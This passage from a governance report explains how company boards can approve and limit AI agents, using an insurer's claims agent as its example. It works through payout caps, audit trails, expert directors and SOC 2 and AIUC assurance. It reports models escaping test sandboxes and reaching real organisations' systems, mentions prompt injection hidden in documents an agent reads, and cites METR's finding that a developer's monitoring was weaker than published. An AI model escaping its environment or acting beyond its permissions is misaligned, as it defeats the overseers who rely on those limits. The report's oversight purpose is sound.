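Government advice also favours setting limits. In May 2026, six cyber security agencies from five countries jointly published the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to a summary by CISA (2026), one of the two US agencies involved, the guidance advises companies not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems.

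A board can also require management to release an agent in stages. IMDA describes how GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced AI coding assistants in October 2025. At first only its own staff could use them, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. GovTech later began extending them to other government agencies, with contractors to follow. The insurer might start by letting the claims agent pay out a total of $10,000 a day, and raise this limit only after assessors had physically inspected a sample of the claims it paid. The board should write down the condition for moving to the next stage before the first one starts, so that the savings don't influence what it requires.

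Last, somebody has to be able to switch the agent off. Evans and colleagues say that staff should be able to stop an agent immediately without specialist knowledge, and that companies should test this as they test other emergency plans. IDC's *The Audit Trail That Doesn’t Exist* (2026) reports that 35% of security leaders cannot shut down a rogue agent, although it is a marketing article and doesn't explain the survey behind the figure. A switch is also of little use if the company can't manage without the agent. If the insurer has let its small-claims handlers go, somebody must explain who will deal with 600 claims the next morning, and a drill that stops the agent for a full working day would show whether that plan works.

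### The most the claims agent could lose

Directors can work out roughly how much money is at stake without knowing anything about the model. With only the $5,000 cap on each payment, the exposure is the cap, times the number of payments a day, times the days it takes to notice a fault and stop the agent. If that takes two days, the exposure is

$5,000 × 600 × 2 = $6 million.

If the board adds a daily cap of $250,000 on the agent's total payments, and the company shortens the time it takes to notice a problem to one day, the exposure falls to $250,000. Most of the improvement comes from the cap, which cuts the exposure by a factor of twelve, while faster noticing only halves it.

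The daily cap also limits exposure if the number of payments rises. The $6 million figure assumes the agent makes its usual 600 payments a day. If a fraud ring discovered the fault and sent in enough claims to bring the number to 3,000 a day, the exposure over two days would be $30 million. With the daily cap, it would be $500,000 however many claims arrived.

A cap can also be too tight. If the insurer's small claims average $350, the agent normally pays out $210,000 a day, which is somewhat below the cap. If a hailstorm doubled the number of claims, the agent would reach the cap with about 40% of the day's claims, by value, still unpaid, and customers with broken windows would have to wait for a claims handler. Management will want permission to raise the cap in such weeks, and the directors need to decide beforehand who can approve an increase, how large it can be and how long it can last.

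The $250,000 figure is correct only for faults that somebody notices within a day. Suppose fraudsters submit 12 false claims a day for $3,000 each. If the other 588 payments stay at the usual average, the agent pays out about $242,000 a day and never reaches its cap. After ninety days, the insurer has lost $3.2 million. A daily cap protects well against sudden, large losses but poorly against small, steady ones, so the insurer still needs assessors to inspect cars.

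Limits can still help a board that cannot tell which proposals are good. In the earlier example of 100 proposals, approving everything leaves the company $40 million better off, and the board that caught half the unsound ones raised this to $56 million. Now suppose a board approves everything but sets limits on the agents. The limits cut the average loss from each of the 10 unsound agents from $5 million to $250,000, but delays and extra handling reduce the value of each of the 90 sound ones from $1 million to $800,000. The company ends up $69.5 million better off.

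The result depends heavily on whether the limits work. If faults run for ten days instead of one, each unsound agent loses $2.5 million and the total falls to $47 million. If the limits fail completely, the company has still paid for them, and the total is $22 million. This board's approval is also not informative in the sense used so far, because the board approves unsound agents as readily as sound ones. If the limits work, an outsider can infer from the approval that the company could afford the agent's failure.

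If a company has many agents, its board needs to set a limit on their total payouts as well as a limit for each agent. Eleven agents capped at $250,000 a day each could together pay out $2.75 million a day, and a single bad model update might affect all of them at once.

### What a director can verify

The exposure calculation is simple, but some of its inputs are much easier to check than others.

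| Number | What a lay director can see | What the director must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| $5,000 a payment | A test payment of $5,001 fails | The agent can't split one claim into several payments |
| 600 payments a day | The count on the bank statement | The count can't jump to 3,000 |
| $250,000 a day in total | Payments stop at the cap during a test | The agent has no route to another account |
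| One day to notice a fault | How fast staff find false claims planted as a test | How fast they would find a fault nobody thought to plant |
| Time to stop the agent | A timed drill, checked against the last payment on the bank statement | A real emergency would go as smoothly |

A director should ask to see a limit block an action. A ledger with no payments above $5,000 is weak evidence that a $5,000 limit works, because the agent may never have tried to exceed it.

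The time to notice a fault is the hardest number to verify and the one executives are most likely to guess. Planted claims help, but even if staff found all 20 within a day, they could still be missing as many as one in seven of the same kind, at the usual 95% confidence. The number would matter less if the insurer held every payment for a day. Staff who noticed a fault within that day could cancel the payments before any money was lost, though honest customers would get their money a day later.

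Directors can also test the company's records by asking management to reconstruct what an agent did. Magee (2026), in *Ensuring Financial Integrity in an Agentic AI Workflow*, describes an audit committee that asks what happened in a transaction, who authorised the scope of the agent's work and whether a human reviewed the result. Magee, who sits on a company board, says most management teams could not reconstruct the trail. He advises boards to oversee management's audits of agent transactions, and recommends a trail with seven components, from a register of models to a review of directors' liability insurance. Sharma proposes a "synthetic subpoena" drill, in which executives defend one high-stakes decision by an agent as though a court had demanded an explanation. If they cannot trace the decision back to a defined objective and a human intention, Sharma thinks the agent should not be running.

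For the claims agent, a director could pick 30 payments and ask for the claim, the documents, the version of the instructions in force and the name of whoever set the permissions. If one payment in ten had no usable record, a random sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 96% of the time. The director should pick from the bank statement rather than the agent's log, since a payment missing from the log would otherwise never come up. KPMG points out that when agents use shared accounts, the audit trail is weaker because it is hard to tell which agent acted. IMDA cautions that the reasoning a model writes out may not faithfully explain its actions, so the agent's own account of why it paid shouldn't count as a record of the reason. Even a perfect reconstruction of how a payment was made wouldn't establish whether the car was really damaged.

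### Whether the limits are real

Critics object that a limit is itself a technical claim. "The agent can't reach any other account" is a statement about networks, passwords and permissions, and a lay director may be no better at judging it than at judging the model.

In 2026, several of the companies that build the most advanced models found that they had been wrong about limits of this kind. In July, OpenAI revealed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and breached another company, Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how models in six of those runs had reached the internet and gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no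 internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with the outside firm that ran the test environment, and neither company knew. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), by late September Anthropic had reported a fourth case and Meta had also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

These tests measured hacking ability, and Anthropic ran its own without the safeguards that its released models have, so they are a poor guide to how often a claims agent would escape its limits. They are better evidence on whether expert organisations know what their own limits are. OpenAI's models got through a barrier, while Anthropic's barrier was missing, which somebody could probably have discovered by trying to open a website from one of the test machines. A director who insists on seeing a limit block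 something has a fair chance of catching a missing barrier, but a demonstration is unlikely to reveal a flaw that nobody knows about.

The incidents also cast doubt on any promise to notice a fault within a day. Anthropic's earliest cases dated from April, but it didn't find them until 24 July, at least 85 days later. At $250,000 a day, that delay would cost the insurer about $21 million. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed anything either. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm that drew lessons from the case for companies using agents, observed that the evidence had existed all along, but nobody had looked at it until an unrelated event prompted them to.

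The best reply to the objection is that a company can often choose limits that don't depend on the agent obeying them. IMDA advises companies to block an agent's access to a tool rather than instruct it not to use the tool. Instructions are a weak barrier, partly because attackers can hide their own instructions in the material an agent reads, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners explain. For the claims agent, this material could be a repair estimate. IMDA also describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling for the total transfer, and separate hardware blocks anything outside the authorised terms.

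More simply, the insurer's finance department could open a separate bank account for the claims agent, with no overdraft, and top it up to $250,000 each morning. Even if the agent made a mistake or a fraudster took control of it, it could not spend more than the account held. Directors would have to trust that the agent had no access to the company's other accounts, which outside testers could try to disprove. But they would be relying mainly on a bank, which they have plenty of experience doing.

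This reply works well for money and less well for other kinds of harm. No equivalent of a bank balance limits how many medical reports an agent could leak from the claim files. The insurer can restrict which files the agent opens, but the directors must then again trust a technical claim about permissions. Limits also do little to stop an agent from causing harm while staying within them. Sharma gives the example of a purchasing agent that negotiates so hard for small savings that it ruins a critical supplier. Evans and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to reduce waiting times and starts cancelling customers' unresolved requests. A board might have barred either action if it had thought of it. To foresee such cases, directors need somebody who knows the business well, though not necessarily AI.

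### When the approved agent changes

Critics also object that an approval becomes outdated as the agent changes. Evans and colleagues point out that vendors may update the underlying model without notice, so the company may not even know that its agent has changed. Anthropic's incidents suggest how much a new model could affect an agent's behaviour. One model identified the system it had reached as real and carried on. Another considered that its target might be real but then rejected that possibility. The newest of the three identified its target as real and stopped. Anthropic warns against reading much into three isolated cases, but an insurer whose agent behaves sensibly at the edge of its permissions can't assume that the next model will do the same.

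When an agent's model changes, limits set outside the agent hold up better than an approval of the agent itself. If the agent can spend only from an account holding $250,000, that limit stays the same whichever model is running. The trial results, the error rate and the estimate of how quickly staff would notice a fault go out of date.

So the board can set conditions under which its approval expires. IMDA recommends defining in advance what triggers a review, such as changes to the model or its tools, changes in the business, worsening performance and new regulation. It suggests a lighter review for minor changes, such as refined instructions, and a full one for a new model or greater autonomy. If the board had to approve every edit to the instructions, the directors would soon approve them without reading them. The insurer's board might instead decide only on changes that raise the maximum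 loss the agent could cause or add to the list of what it may do. A new model would change neither, so the risk officer could approve it after repeating the inspection of 200 claims, and report the result to the audit committee.

A manager who wants to avoid going to the board has an incentive to call a change small. Lowenstein Sandler's questions for companies include whether they have records of what has changed in an AI system since its approval, who approved each change and when. A director or an internal auditor could compare those records with one agent's live settings and ask the agent's owner to explain any differences.

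A trigger also fails if nobody knows the change has happened. Evans and colleagues advise boards to ask whether contracts oblige AI vendors to give notice of changes, though APRA found little sign of such terms. The insurer's board could guard against this by making its approval lapse after six months, even if nobody believes the model has changed. Assessors would then have to go out and inspect another 200 claims before the agent could continue paying.

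## The view that boards need technical experts of their own

Even with well-chosen limits, the insurer's directors have to take some technical claims on trust, such as the claim that the agent can't reach a second bank account. A lay director can ask a good question about such a claim and still not know whether the answer is sound. People who want technical experts on boards think at least one director should be able to judge such answers.

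### Telling a weak answer from a strong one

Suppose a director puts four questions to the insurer's technology team. The table gives two possible answers to each.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent pay from another account? | Its instructions forbid it. | Its login works for one account. We tried it on the others and the bank refused. |
| How accurate is it? | It was right on 98% of 2,000 past claims. | It caught 31 of the 40 false claims and wrongly doubted 12 of the 1,960 valid ones. |
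| Did you test it on fresh claims? | Yes, on last year's. | Yes, on claims that nobody had looked at while writing the instructions. |
| What if the vendor changes the model? | The vendor tests every release thoroughly. | We stay on the old version until the new one passes our own tests. |

All the weak answers could be true. But if 40 of the 2,000 claims were false, an agent that paid every claim would also have been right 98% of the time. A director who had tested software for a living would probably notice this and ask again, while a retired retail executive might accept the four reassuring answers.

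An expert can also stop a board from refusing a good agent just because the explanation made people uneasy. In the earlier notation, an expert should raise b, the rate at which the board refuses unsound proposals, and lower g, the rate at which it refuses sound ones.

### The financial expert as a precedent

US law has reflected a similar assumption about accounting since 2002. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes public companies disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert and, if it has none, explain why. According to Governance Intelligence's *Corporate directors don their green eyeshades* (2005), the share of S&P 500 boards naming at least one rose from 21% in 2003 to 91% in 2004, and the number of named experts rose from 146 to 832. Nearly half of the experts who joined audit committees in 2004 were new to the board, so companies did recruit. But the increase was so fast that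 it probably also includes many directors who already had the expertise and were only newly named as experts.

Regulators first proposed a narrow definition of the expert, covering mainly accountants, and then adopted a broad one that admits people with other financial experience. Defond, Hann and Hu (2005), in *Does the Market Value Financial Expertise on Audit Committees*, tested whether investors cared about the difference. They studied 702 outside directors appointed to audit committees before the Act came into force, and measured how far each company's share price moved, beyond what the wider market would explain, over the three days around the announcement. Prices rose when companies appointed accounting experts but did not react to the appointment of other financial experts. The rise was concentrated in companies that already had fairly strong governance. An earlier and smaller study,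 *Market reaction to voluntary announcements of audit committee appointments*, also found a positive reaction to financial expertise, in 136 appointments between 1990 and 2001.

This method accounts fairly well for the possibility that better-run companies choose better directors, because the share price before the announcement already reflects how well the company is run. It still measures what investors expected, and they may have taken the appointment as a sign that other improvements were coming. If the result carries over to AI, the insurer should look for somebody who has tested or secured systems like the claims agent. An executive who once ran a company that bought some AI would be more like the financial experts whom investors ignored.

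Courts and regulators have pushed for other kinds of expert. *Specialist Directors* (Shapira and Nili, 2024) describes how Boeing's directors settled a shareholder lawsuit over the 737 Max crashes. The settlement included a payment of $237 million, and the company agreed to appoint a director with expertise in aircraft safety and to keep at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety. The US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed in 2022 that companies disclose whether a director has cybersecurity expertise, but left this out of its final rules.

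### Bank boards in the financial crisis

Approving AI agents is more like what bank boards did before 2008 than like approving ordinary accounts, because many bank directors did not understand the complicated products they were approving. In *Subprime Crisis and Board (In-)Competence*, Hau and Thum (2009) used the biographies of 593 supervisory board members at Germany's 29 largest banks to score each person on 14 yes-or-no criteria. These covered education, management and finance, such as whether the person had ever worked in a bank or in US financial markets. For the 25 banks with usable figures, they compared the board's average score with the bank's losses from the start of 2007 to September 2008.

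Banks whose boards had more financial experience lost less. Hau and Thum calculate that losses relative to assets were 46% lower when that experience was one standard deviation higher, but their equation uses logarithms, and converting them exactly gives about 37%. Neither education nor management experience had a statistically significant link with losses.

The weakest boards were mostly at state-owned banks, where politicians and officials held many of the seats. At private banks, 21% of the owners' representatives had experience of US financial markets, compared with 3% at state-owned banks.

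Hau and Thum recognized that the cause might run the other way, since a reckless chief executive would want directors who don't ask questions. They therefore used only the variation in competence that they could predict from state ownership and the share of political appointees, neither of which a chief executive controls. The link with losses remained. But this technique works only if state ownership affected losses solely through the board's competence. State-owned banks also had thin profits, which may have tempted them into riskier investments, and a public guarantee that had long made borrowing cheap. Hau and Thum considered both points, and discounted the guarantee partly because state-owned banks had borrowed less relative to their equity than private ones. Their explanation is plausible, but a sample of 25 banks is too small to confirm it.

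They also suggest that a competent board might have helped either by questioning the bank's investments or by hiring better executives. They think the second explanation fits better with reports that German supervisory boards seldom examined investment strategy. If they are right, an expert on the insurer's board might do more good by helping to choose the head of technology than by studying the paper on the claims agent.

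The results for American banks were very different. *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance* (Minton, Taillard and Williamson, 2014) found that US banks with more financial experts among their independent directors took more risk before the crisis. These banks performed slightly better in those years and much worse during the crisis. A draft of the study, *Do Independence and Financial Expertise of the Board Matter for Risk Taking* (2010), covered between 193 and 322 institutions a year from 2003 to 2008, each with more than $1 billion in assets. The average share of experts among independent directors rose from 22% to 27% over that period. Large banks with more experts held less capital to absorb losses, but they had not lent more against property.

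Minton and colleagues checked whether powerful chief executives had picked experts who would approve whatever they wanted, and found that this did not explain the result. They could not rule out that banks already inclined to take risks attracted financial experts. Without the experts, those banks might have done even worse.

The difference isn't simply between Germany and America. *Impact of Supervisory Board Members' Professional Background on Banks' Risk-Taking* (Froneberg, Kiesel and Schiereck, 2015) covers 200 German cooperative banks from 2004 to 2009. Banks with more financial expertise on the board took more risk and performed no better.

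Hau, Radach and Thum later reviewed the research in *Is Insufficient Supervisory Board Competence a Risk Factor for Banks?* (2024). They report that most studies since 2009 link competent boards to better bank performance, but concede that this is not direct evidence that competent boards cause it. Their table of studies omits Minton and colleagues and Froneberg and colleagues, which makes the agreement among studies look stronger than it is.

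### Why expertise can bring more risk

A director who understands a risky product can see both what might go wrong with it and how to make money from it. Minton and colleagues suggest that financial experts were more comfortable with complex instruments. Their other explanation is that the experts served shareholders, who can gain from risks that others partly bear. Suppose a bank has $100 of assets and owes $95 to depositors, so the shareholders' stake is $5. On average, the bank gains nothing from a bet with equal chances of winning and losing $10. But the shareholders either gain $10 or lose their $5, an average gain of $2.50, because depositors or the government cover the other $5 of the loss. A director who understands this and is loyal to shareholders has a reason to vote for the bet.

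AI agents can divide gains and losses in a similar way. If the claims agent rejects valid claims, the insurer saves money at its customers' expense, at least until they complain or a regulator notices. An expert director would probably see this sooner than a lay one, but whether the expert would object depends on their loyalties.

More risk isn't always a sign of failure, either. If an expert rightly persuades a nervous board to approve good agents, the company will run more agents and be more exposed if they all go wrong at once. The bank studies measured losses during the worst crisis in decades, when a habit of approving risks would look worst.

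The kind of expertise a board has may matter more than the amount. The German directors who seemed to help had worked in finance, whereas a business degree made no clear difference. Minton and colleagues used a broader definition of expertise that included economics professors and the finance chiefs of non-financial companies. Hau and colleagues quote the journalist Dirk Schütz on Credit Suisse, whose directors included Sebastian Thrun, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur known for self-driving cars, but had little banking expertise between them. The bank failed in 2023. One case proves little, but a board can include a talented technologist and still have nobody who understands the company's main risk. The insurer would need someone who could recognise weak tests and loose permissions, and someone who knew how garages inflate repair bills.

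Even a legal duty to be competent may not change boards much. Since 2009, German law has required a bank's supervisory board as a whole to have the knowledge it needs to do its job. Hau and colleagues scored the boards of 17 large banks again in 2023 and found them only slightly more competent than in 2008, and nearly the same banks scored lowest. The regulator had rejected very few candidates.

### Directors who know about cybersecurity or AI

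Lowry, Vance and Vance (2026), in *Inexpert Supervision*, studied a problem much like the insurer's. They interviewed 20 directors, some of them cybersecurity experts, along with 11 cybersecurity executives and 7 consultants. The directors without expertise generally tried to do the job properly, but their oversight was mostly symbolic, even when they did the same things as the experts. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Gap Between Cybersecurity Oversight and Boardroom Expertise* (2025), a summary of the same research, reports that fewer than 15% of 1,000 randomly chosen US public companies disclosed a director with cybersecurity experience.

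This is the best evidence for the experts' side, because it examines how oversight works rather than comparing profits. It still has a version of the selection problem, since companies that appoint a security expert may already have executives who take security seriously and give better answers. Thirty-eight interviews also can't show how often symbolic oversight occurs or how much damage it does.

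Lay directors may do better with the claims agent than with cybersecurity. A company that has had no known break-ins may be secure, lucky or unaware that somebody is already inside, and a director without training can't tell which. With a claim, by contrast, an assessor can inspect the car and report whether the damage is real. An agent that managed the insurer's passwords would be much more like the cases in the interviews.

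Counting security breaches could give a misleading picture of whether experts on boards help. Experts may look useful because careful companies are the ones that appoint them, or harmful because companies appoint them just after a serious breach.

Studies of AI expertise on boards are weaker. CFI.co's *Boards and AI* (2026) reports MIT research in which companies with digital and AI expertise on the board had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their industry's average, while those without it were 3.8 points below. Comparing each company with its own industry accounts for differences between industries. But profitable companies can attract sought-after directors, and the reported comparison doesn't account for this. The gap is also suspiciously large, since it is hard to believe that a director or two could add nearly 15 points to a company's return on equity.

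In *Enhancing AI Governance*, a paper from the research institute of the index company MSCI, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood doubt that having an expert is enough. They examined 1,120 large and medium-sized companies, and counted an AI expert as integrated into the board only if the expert was independent of management, owned shares in the company or was required to by policy, sat on fewer than four boards in total, and held a meaningful role such as a committee seat. By mid-2025, a quarter of the boards had an AI expert, but only 14% had one who met all four conditions. Experts most often failed to meet the last one. If the insurer's expert is not on the audit committee, he or she may never see the reports it receives about the agent. Tufford and colleagues did not measure whether companies with integrated experts made better decisions about AI, so their conditions are sensible but unproven.

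### What directors say about their own knowledge

Directors want more technical knowledge. In the survey Deloitte and CAQ published in September 2026, 70% of audit committee members named technology, including AI, as the skill that would most improve their committee. In Henderson and Smith's *How Boards Can Lead in a World Remade by AI*, the accounting firm EY says that directors rarely bring direct AI experience from their executive careers.

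When the audit committee members were asked how their committees could become more effective, 41% put better discussion and challenge in meetings among their top three answers, more than chose anything else. A technical expert might provide that challenge, but a chair might also encourage it by giving the claims agent forty minutes on the agenda instead of five.

The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026) openly invited committee members to take part in its survey, so people interested in the subject may be overrepresented. It also asked about AI oversight for the first time this year, so there is no earlier figure for comparison.

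Directors' confidence is a poor measure of what they know. NACD's *2025 Public Company Board Practices and Oversight Survey* (2025) found that respondents were more confident in themselves and their boards on cybersecurity as more of them took courses on it. Lowry and colleagues' interviews suggest that a director can be diligent and still contribute little of substance. None of the surveys in this report asked directors to tell a weak answer from a strong one, although that would be inexpensive to do.

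### When the other directors defer

A board that finds an expert may start leaving AI to that person. Three lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton warn in *Board Oversight of AI* (Gesser, Juergens and Regner, 2026) that colleagues may defer too much to the expert, challenge management less and lose their reason to learn about AI themselves. Shapira and Nili, who interviewed members of nomination committees, call this "authority bias". They also warn of "board washing", in which a company points to its expert to distract from how it behaves.

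If the other directors defer to a technical expert, the board could lose most of the benefit of having one. Suppose that, of the 10 unsound proposals in the earlier example, 4 have technical flaws, such as loose permissions, and 6 have business flaws, such as a failure to allow for dishonest garages. A lay board that catches half of the business flaws and a tenth of the technical ones stops 3.4 bad proposals on average. Adding an expert who catches three-quarters of the technical flaws raises the total to 6, provided the other directors keep looking for business flaws. If they leave everything to the expert, who catches only a tenth of the business flaws, the total falls to 3.6, barely more than the lay board stopped alone.

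These rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how far boards defer to AI experts. Deference is reasonable on questions the expert understands, but directors may wrongly extend it to the rest of the proposal. A chair could reduce this risk by asking the lay directors for their doubts before the expert speaks, and by asking the expert to explain which parts of the proposal he or she could not judge.

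Candidates who combine AI expertise with substantial board experience are also hard to find, according to Corporate Board Member's *Boards May Need To 'Build' Their Own AI-Literate Candidates*. Gesser and colleagues add that people with deep AI expertise have often worked in the technology industry for years and may have conflicts of interest, such as investments in AI companies or business ties to vendors. An expert with shares in the company that sold the insurer its model would be a poor judge of the claims agent, and a board that deferred to that person would have no protection. The lawyers still advise companies to appoint a good candidate if they find one.

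### Old knowledge and selected evidence

Technical knowledge also goes out of date. An engineer who left practice for a board seat in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, might know little about how attackers hide instructions in a repair estimate. Hau and Thum allowed for the same problem in finance by giving directors extra credit for market experience gained after 1990.

Some knowledge lasts much longer, though. Engineers knew long before language models that they should test a system on cases nobody had used to build it, and that a restriction is safer when a separate system enforces it. Most of the strong answers in the table depend on principles like these. The insurer's expert could be useful for years without knowing much about the latest model, as long as they knew when to ask for newer advice.

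A harder problem is that the expert reads the same board papers as everyone else. A director has no staff and attends a few meetings a year. If the technology team presents only its best trial, even a superb engineer may not know there were four others. The expert is more likely to ask how many trials there were, but still has to trust the answer unless someone can check the records.

The board could let the expert talk to engineers without their managers present and choose which logs to read. For the claims agent, an afternoon spent this way might reveal more than several quarterly reports. But a director who spends every week with the technology team begins to help run the project, and would then be partly approving their own work.

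### An adviser, or training for everyone

A board that can't find a suitable director could hire a standing adviser instead. In a foreword to Tufford and colleagues, Glenn Davis of the Council of Institutional Investors suggests having an independent AI expert report regularly to the board, alongside or instead of appointing one as a director. Henderson and Smith propose an AI advisory council. Advisers don't need experience of running a large company, so there are more candidates, and the board can replace one whose knowledge is out of date without waiting for an election. It can also consult a security tester about permissions and a fraud investigator about repair estimates.

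An adviser who worked two days a month for the insurer at $3,000 a day would cost $72,000 a year. Preventing a single $5 million loss would pay for 69 years of the adviser's fees, as long as the adviser didn't also discourage the board from approving good agents. However, directors can defer to an adviser as easily as to a colleague, and an adviser who wants the contract renewed has a good reason to agree with whoever controls the budget. The audit committee, not the head of claims, should therefore hire the adviser, control the budget and set the terms, including the right to examine the agent.

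Training all directors would help reduce deference, since people who understand a little are better able to question an expert. Such training seems uncommon, or at least companies seldom mention it. Henderson and Smith found that only 12% of Fortune 100 companies disclosed AI training for directors in the first eleven months of 2025. They suggest that one sign of successful training is directors asking probing questions that management can't immediately answer. That could be a good sign, but executives can also struggle to answer a question because it is confused.

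The German evidence is mildly discouraging about training, because directors' practical experience was linked with losses but their degrees had no clear link. A short course is unlikely to achieve what a degree didn't, though it could still teach a few specific habits. A director can learn in ten minutes why 98% accuracy may mean nothing, and will then ask about the false claims separately. Judging whether the agent's login works for only one account takes much more experience, and most directors would do better to pay somebody to test it.

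## The view that boards should rely on independent assurance

The insurer's directors already approve the company's accounts, even though they can't check them themselves. They rely on the outside auditor's opinion and the answers to their own questions, rather than recalculating how much the company must set aside for unpaid claims. Supporters of independent assurance think a lay board should approve an AI agent in much the same way.

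An assurance provider measures the agent or its controls against written criteria and signs a conclusion that other people can read, whereas an adviser gives the board a private view. In National Law Review's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI*, accountants argue that they should do this work because they are a regulated profession that already assesses payroll systems and cloud storage. The Journal of Accountancy reports that Robert Seamans of New York University has suggested a new role of "AI auditor", and adds that AI developers rarely let outsiders check their software.

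### How assurance works

An auditor needs written criteria to measure against, such as the accounting standards that specify when a company may count a sale as income. An auditor can't test the statement "the claims agent is safe", but can test "fewer than 1% of its payments are found to be wrong when an assessor inspects the damage".

The auditor and the client then agree on a scope. For the claims agent, the scope would specify the version, the period, the kinds of claim, and whether it covers the bank account and the repair estimates. A flaw outside the scope can't affect the opinion, however serious the flaw.

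Next the auditor gathers evidence, usually by choosing a sample of payments and repeating the checks that the company says it made on them.

Finally, the firm gives its opinion. Accountants distinguish reasonable assurance, a high but not absolute level of confidence, from limited assurance, in which the firm reports only that it came across nothing wrong. The firm can also qualify its opinion, give an adverse one or decline to give one. An "agreed-upon procedures" engagement produces no opinion. The accountant carries out a list of checks that the client has accepted and reports the results, and readers draw their own conclusions. The accounting firm Sensiba sells an engagement of this type for AI, and its *AI Accuracy* lists shorter sales cycles and lower legal liability among the benefits. The results may be sound, but a director who hears that "the auditors have looked at it" should ask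 whether they reached a conclusion.

If the firm is careless, its client can sue it, its regulator can discipline it, and other clients may leave. Third parties who relied on the opinion usually find it harder to sue, depending on the country and the contract. Liability gives the firm a reason to investigate thoroughly, but also to limit what it concludes, because a narrow conclusion is easier to defend in court. The firm may therefore give the insurer's board a careful opinion that doesn't answer the board's question.

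### Controls that exist, controls that work, and the agent itself

SOC 2 is the most common assurance report on software companies in the United States. Licensed accountants use its criteria to assess an organisation's controls over its information systems, as Umesh (2026) explains in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*. The AICPA is the American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity (whether the system's processing is complete and accurate), confidentiality and privacy. Every report covers security, but the client chooses which of the other four to include. Processing integrity matters most for the claims agent, but a vendor could truthfully advertise a clean SOC 2 report that left it out.

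BriefGlance's *Voltaire's SOC 2 Audit Sets New Security Bar for AI in Insurance* explains that a Type 1 SOC 2 report assesses controls at a single point in time, while a Type 2 report assesses whether they worked over a period, typically several months. Neither tests the agent. Suppose the claims agent again accepts doctored repair estimates, so that 4% of its payments are wrong.

| What the insurer buys | What the outsider examines | Could the flawed agent pass? |
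|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Whether suitable controls exist on one date | Yes, if the controls look sensible |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Whether staff followed the controls for several months | Yes, if no control involves looking at the damaged cars |
| Adversarial test | What the agent does with thousands of hostile inputs | Yes, if none of the inputs is a doctored estimate |
| Inspection of 200 random claims | Whether the damage was real | About 4% of the time |

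Power's complaint that auditors check the system of control instead of the work applies to the first two rows. But if a company relies only on tests of the agent, inspectors who visit 200 damaged cars in March can't tell the board whether anyone will repeat the visits when the vendor changes the model in June. A Type 2 report could cover that, if repeating the inspection is one of the controls. The two kinds of evidence complement each other, and a board that can afford only one at a time should probably test the agent before launch and examine the controls once there are some months of records.

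### What companies can buy

In October 2026, AICPA and a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), announced a joint offering that pairs a SOC 2 examination with certification against AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. The standard includes technical tests of the agent, repeated every quarter. Bramwell (2026) reports in *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* that the two organizations call the offering the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents.

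AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors, including a co-founder of Anthropic, and planned to sell insurance, audits and certification for agents, according to Fortune (2025). Its standard covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. According to Schellman, an assessment firm that works with AIUC, AIUC runs thousands of adversarial scenarios based on real incidents and issues the certificate, while Schellman collects the audit evidence and writes the detailed report. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation to do the same job as Schellman, says the auditor must review the agent's production code, configuration and logs.

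The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that helped develop the standard, says the process usually takes four to eight weeks. A company with many agents typically starts with the riskiest, meaning those with the most independence, the most sensitive data or the worst consequences if they fail. AIUC's staff find gaps in the company's safeguards and help close them before the assessment.

KPMG had one of its own agentic systems certified. According to CFO Dive, the tests found no critical or major vulnerabilities, and a KPMG executive advised companies to match the level of certification to an agent's purpose, authority and access, since not every agent needs it. That is sensible advice for the insurer, which might certify the claims agent but not an agent that drafts meeting notes.

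Quarterly retesting only partly addresses the problem of agents that change after approval, because it leaves up to three months between tests. If an agent passes 3,000 tests without a failure, its failure rate on tests of that kind is probably below one in a thousand, but this does not show how it would handle frauds that the tests left out. If the claims agent's vendor holds the certificate, the tests may have covered a standard version of the product without the insurer's instructions, bank account or $5,000 cap.

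Deloitte, EY and PwC have confirmed that they are developing AI assurance services, which *Demand for AI trust fuels new audit frontier* (Scottish Financial News) describes as a significant new source of revenue for them. PwC UK (2025) says its assurance over AI controls is distinct from the advice it already sells on managing AI risk. *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026) explains that an AICPA practice aid advises financial auditors to establish early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. AICPA is also rewriting the SOC 2 criteria, and *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that comments are open until 15 January 2027. A board that buys a SOC 2 report this winter is therefore relying on criteria that may soon change.

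### What outsiders found at Anthropic

Certification of agents is too new for anyone to know how often it catches a bad one. The most informative public example of outside review concerns a developer's models rather than a customer's agent. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers its Claude models pose. It rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings (serious harm from a model acting against its developer's intentions) as "low". The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the previous rating was "very low".

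METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed this part of the assessment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, broadly agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

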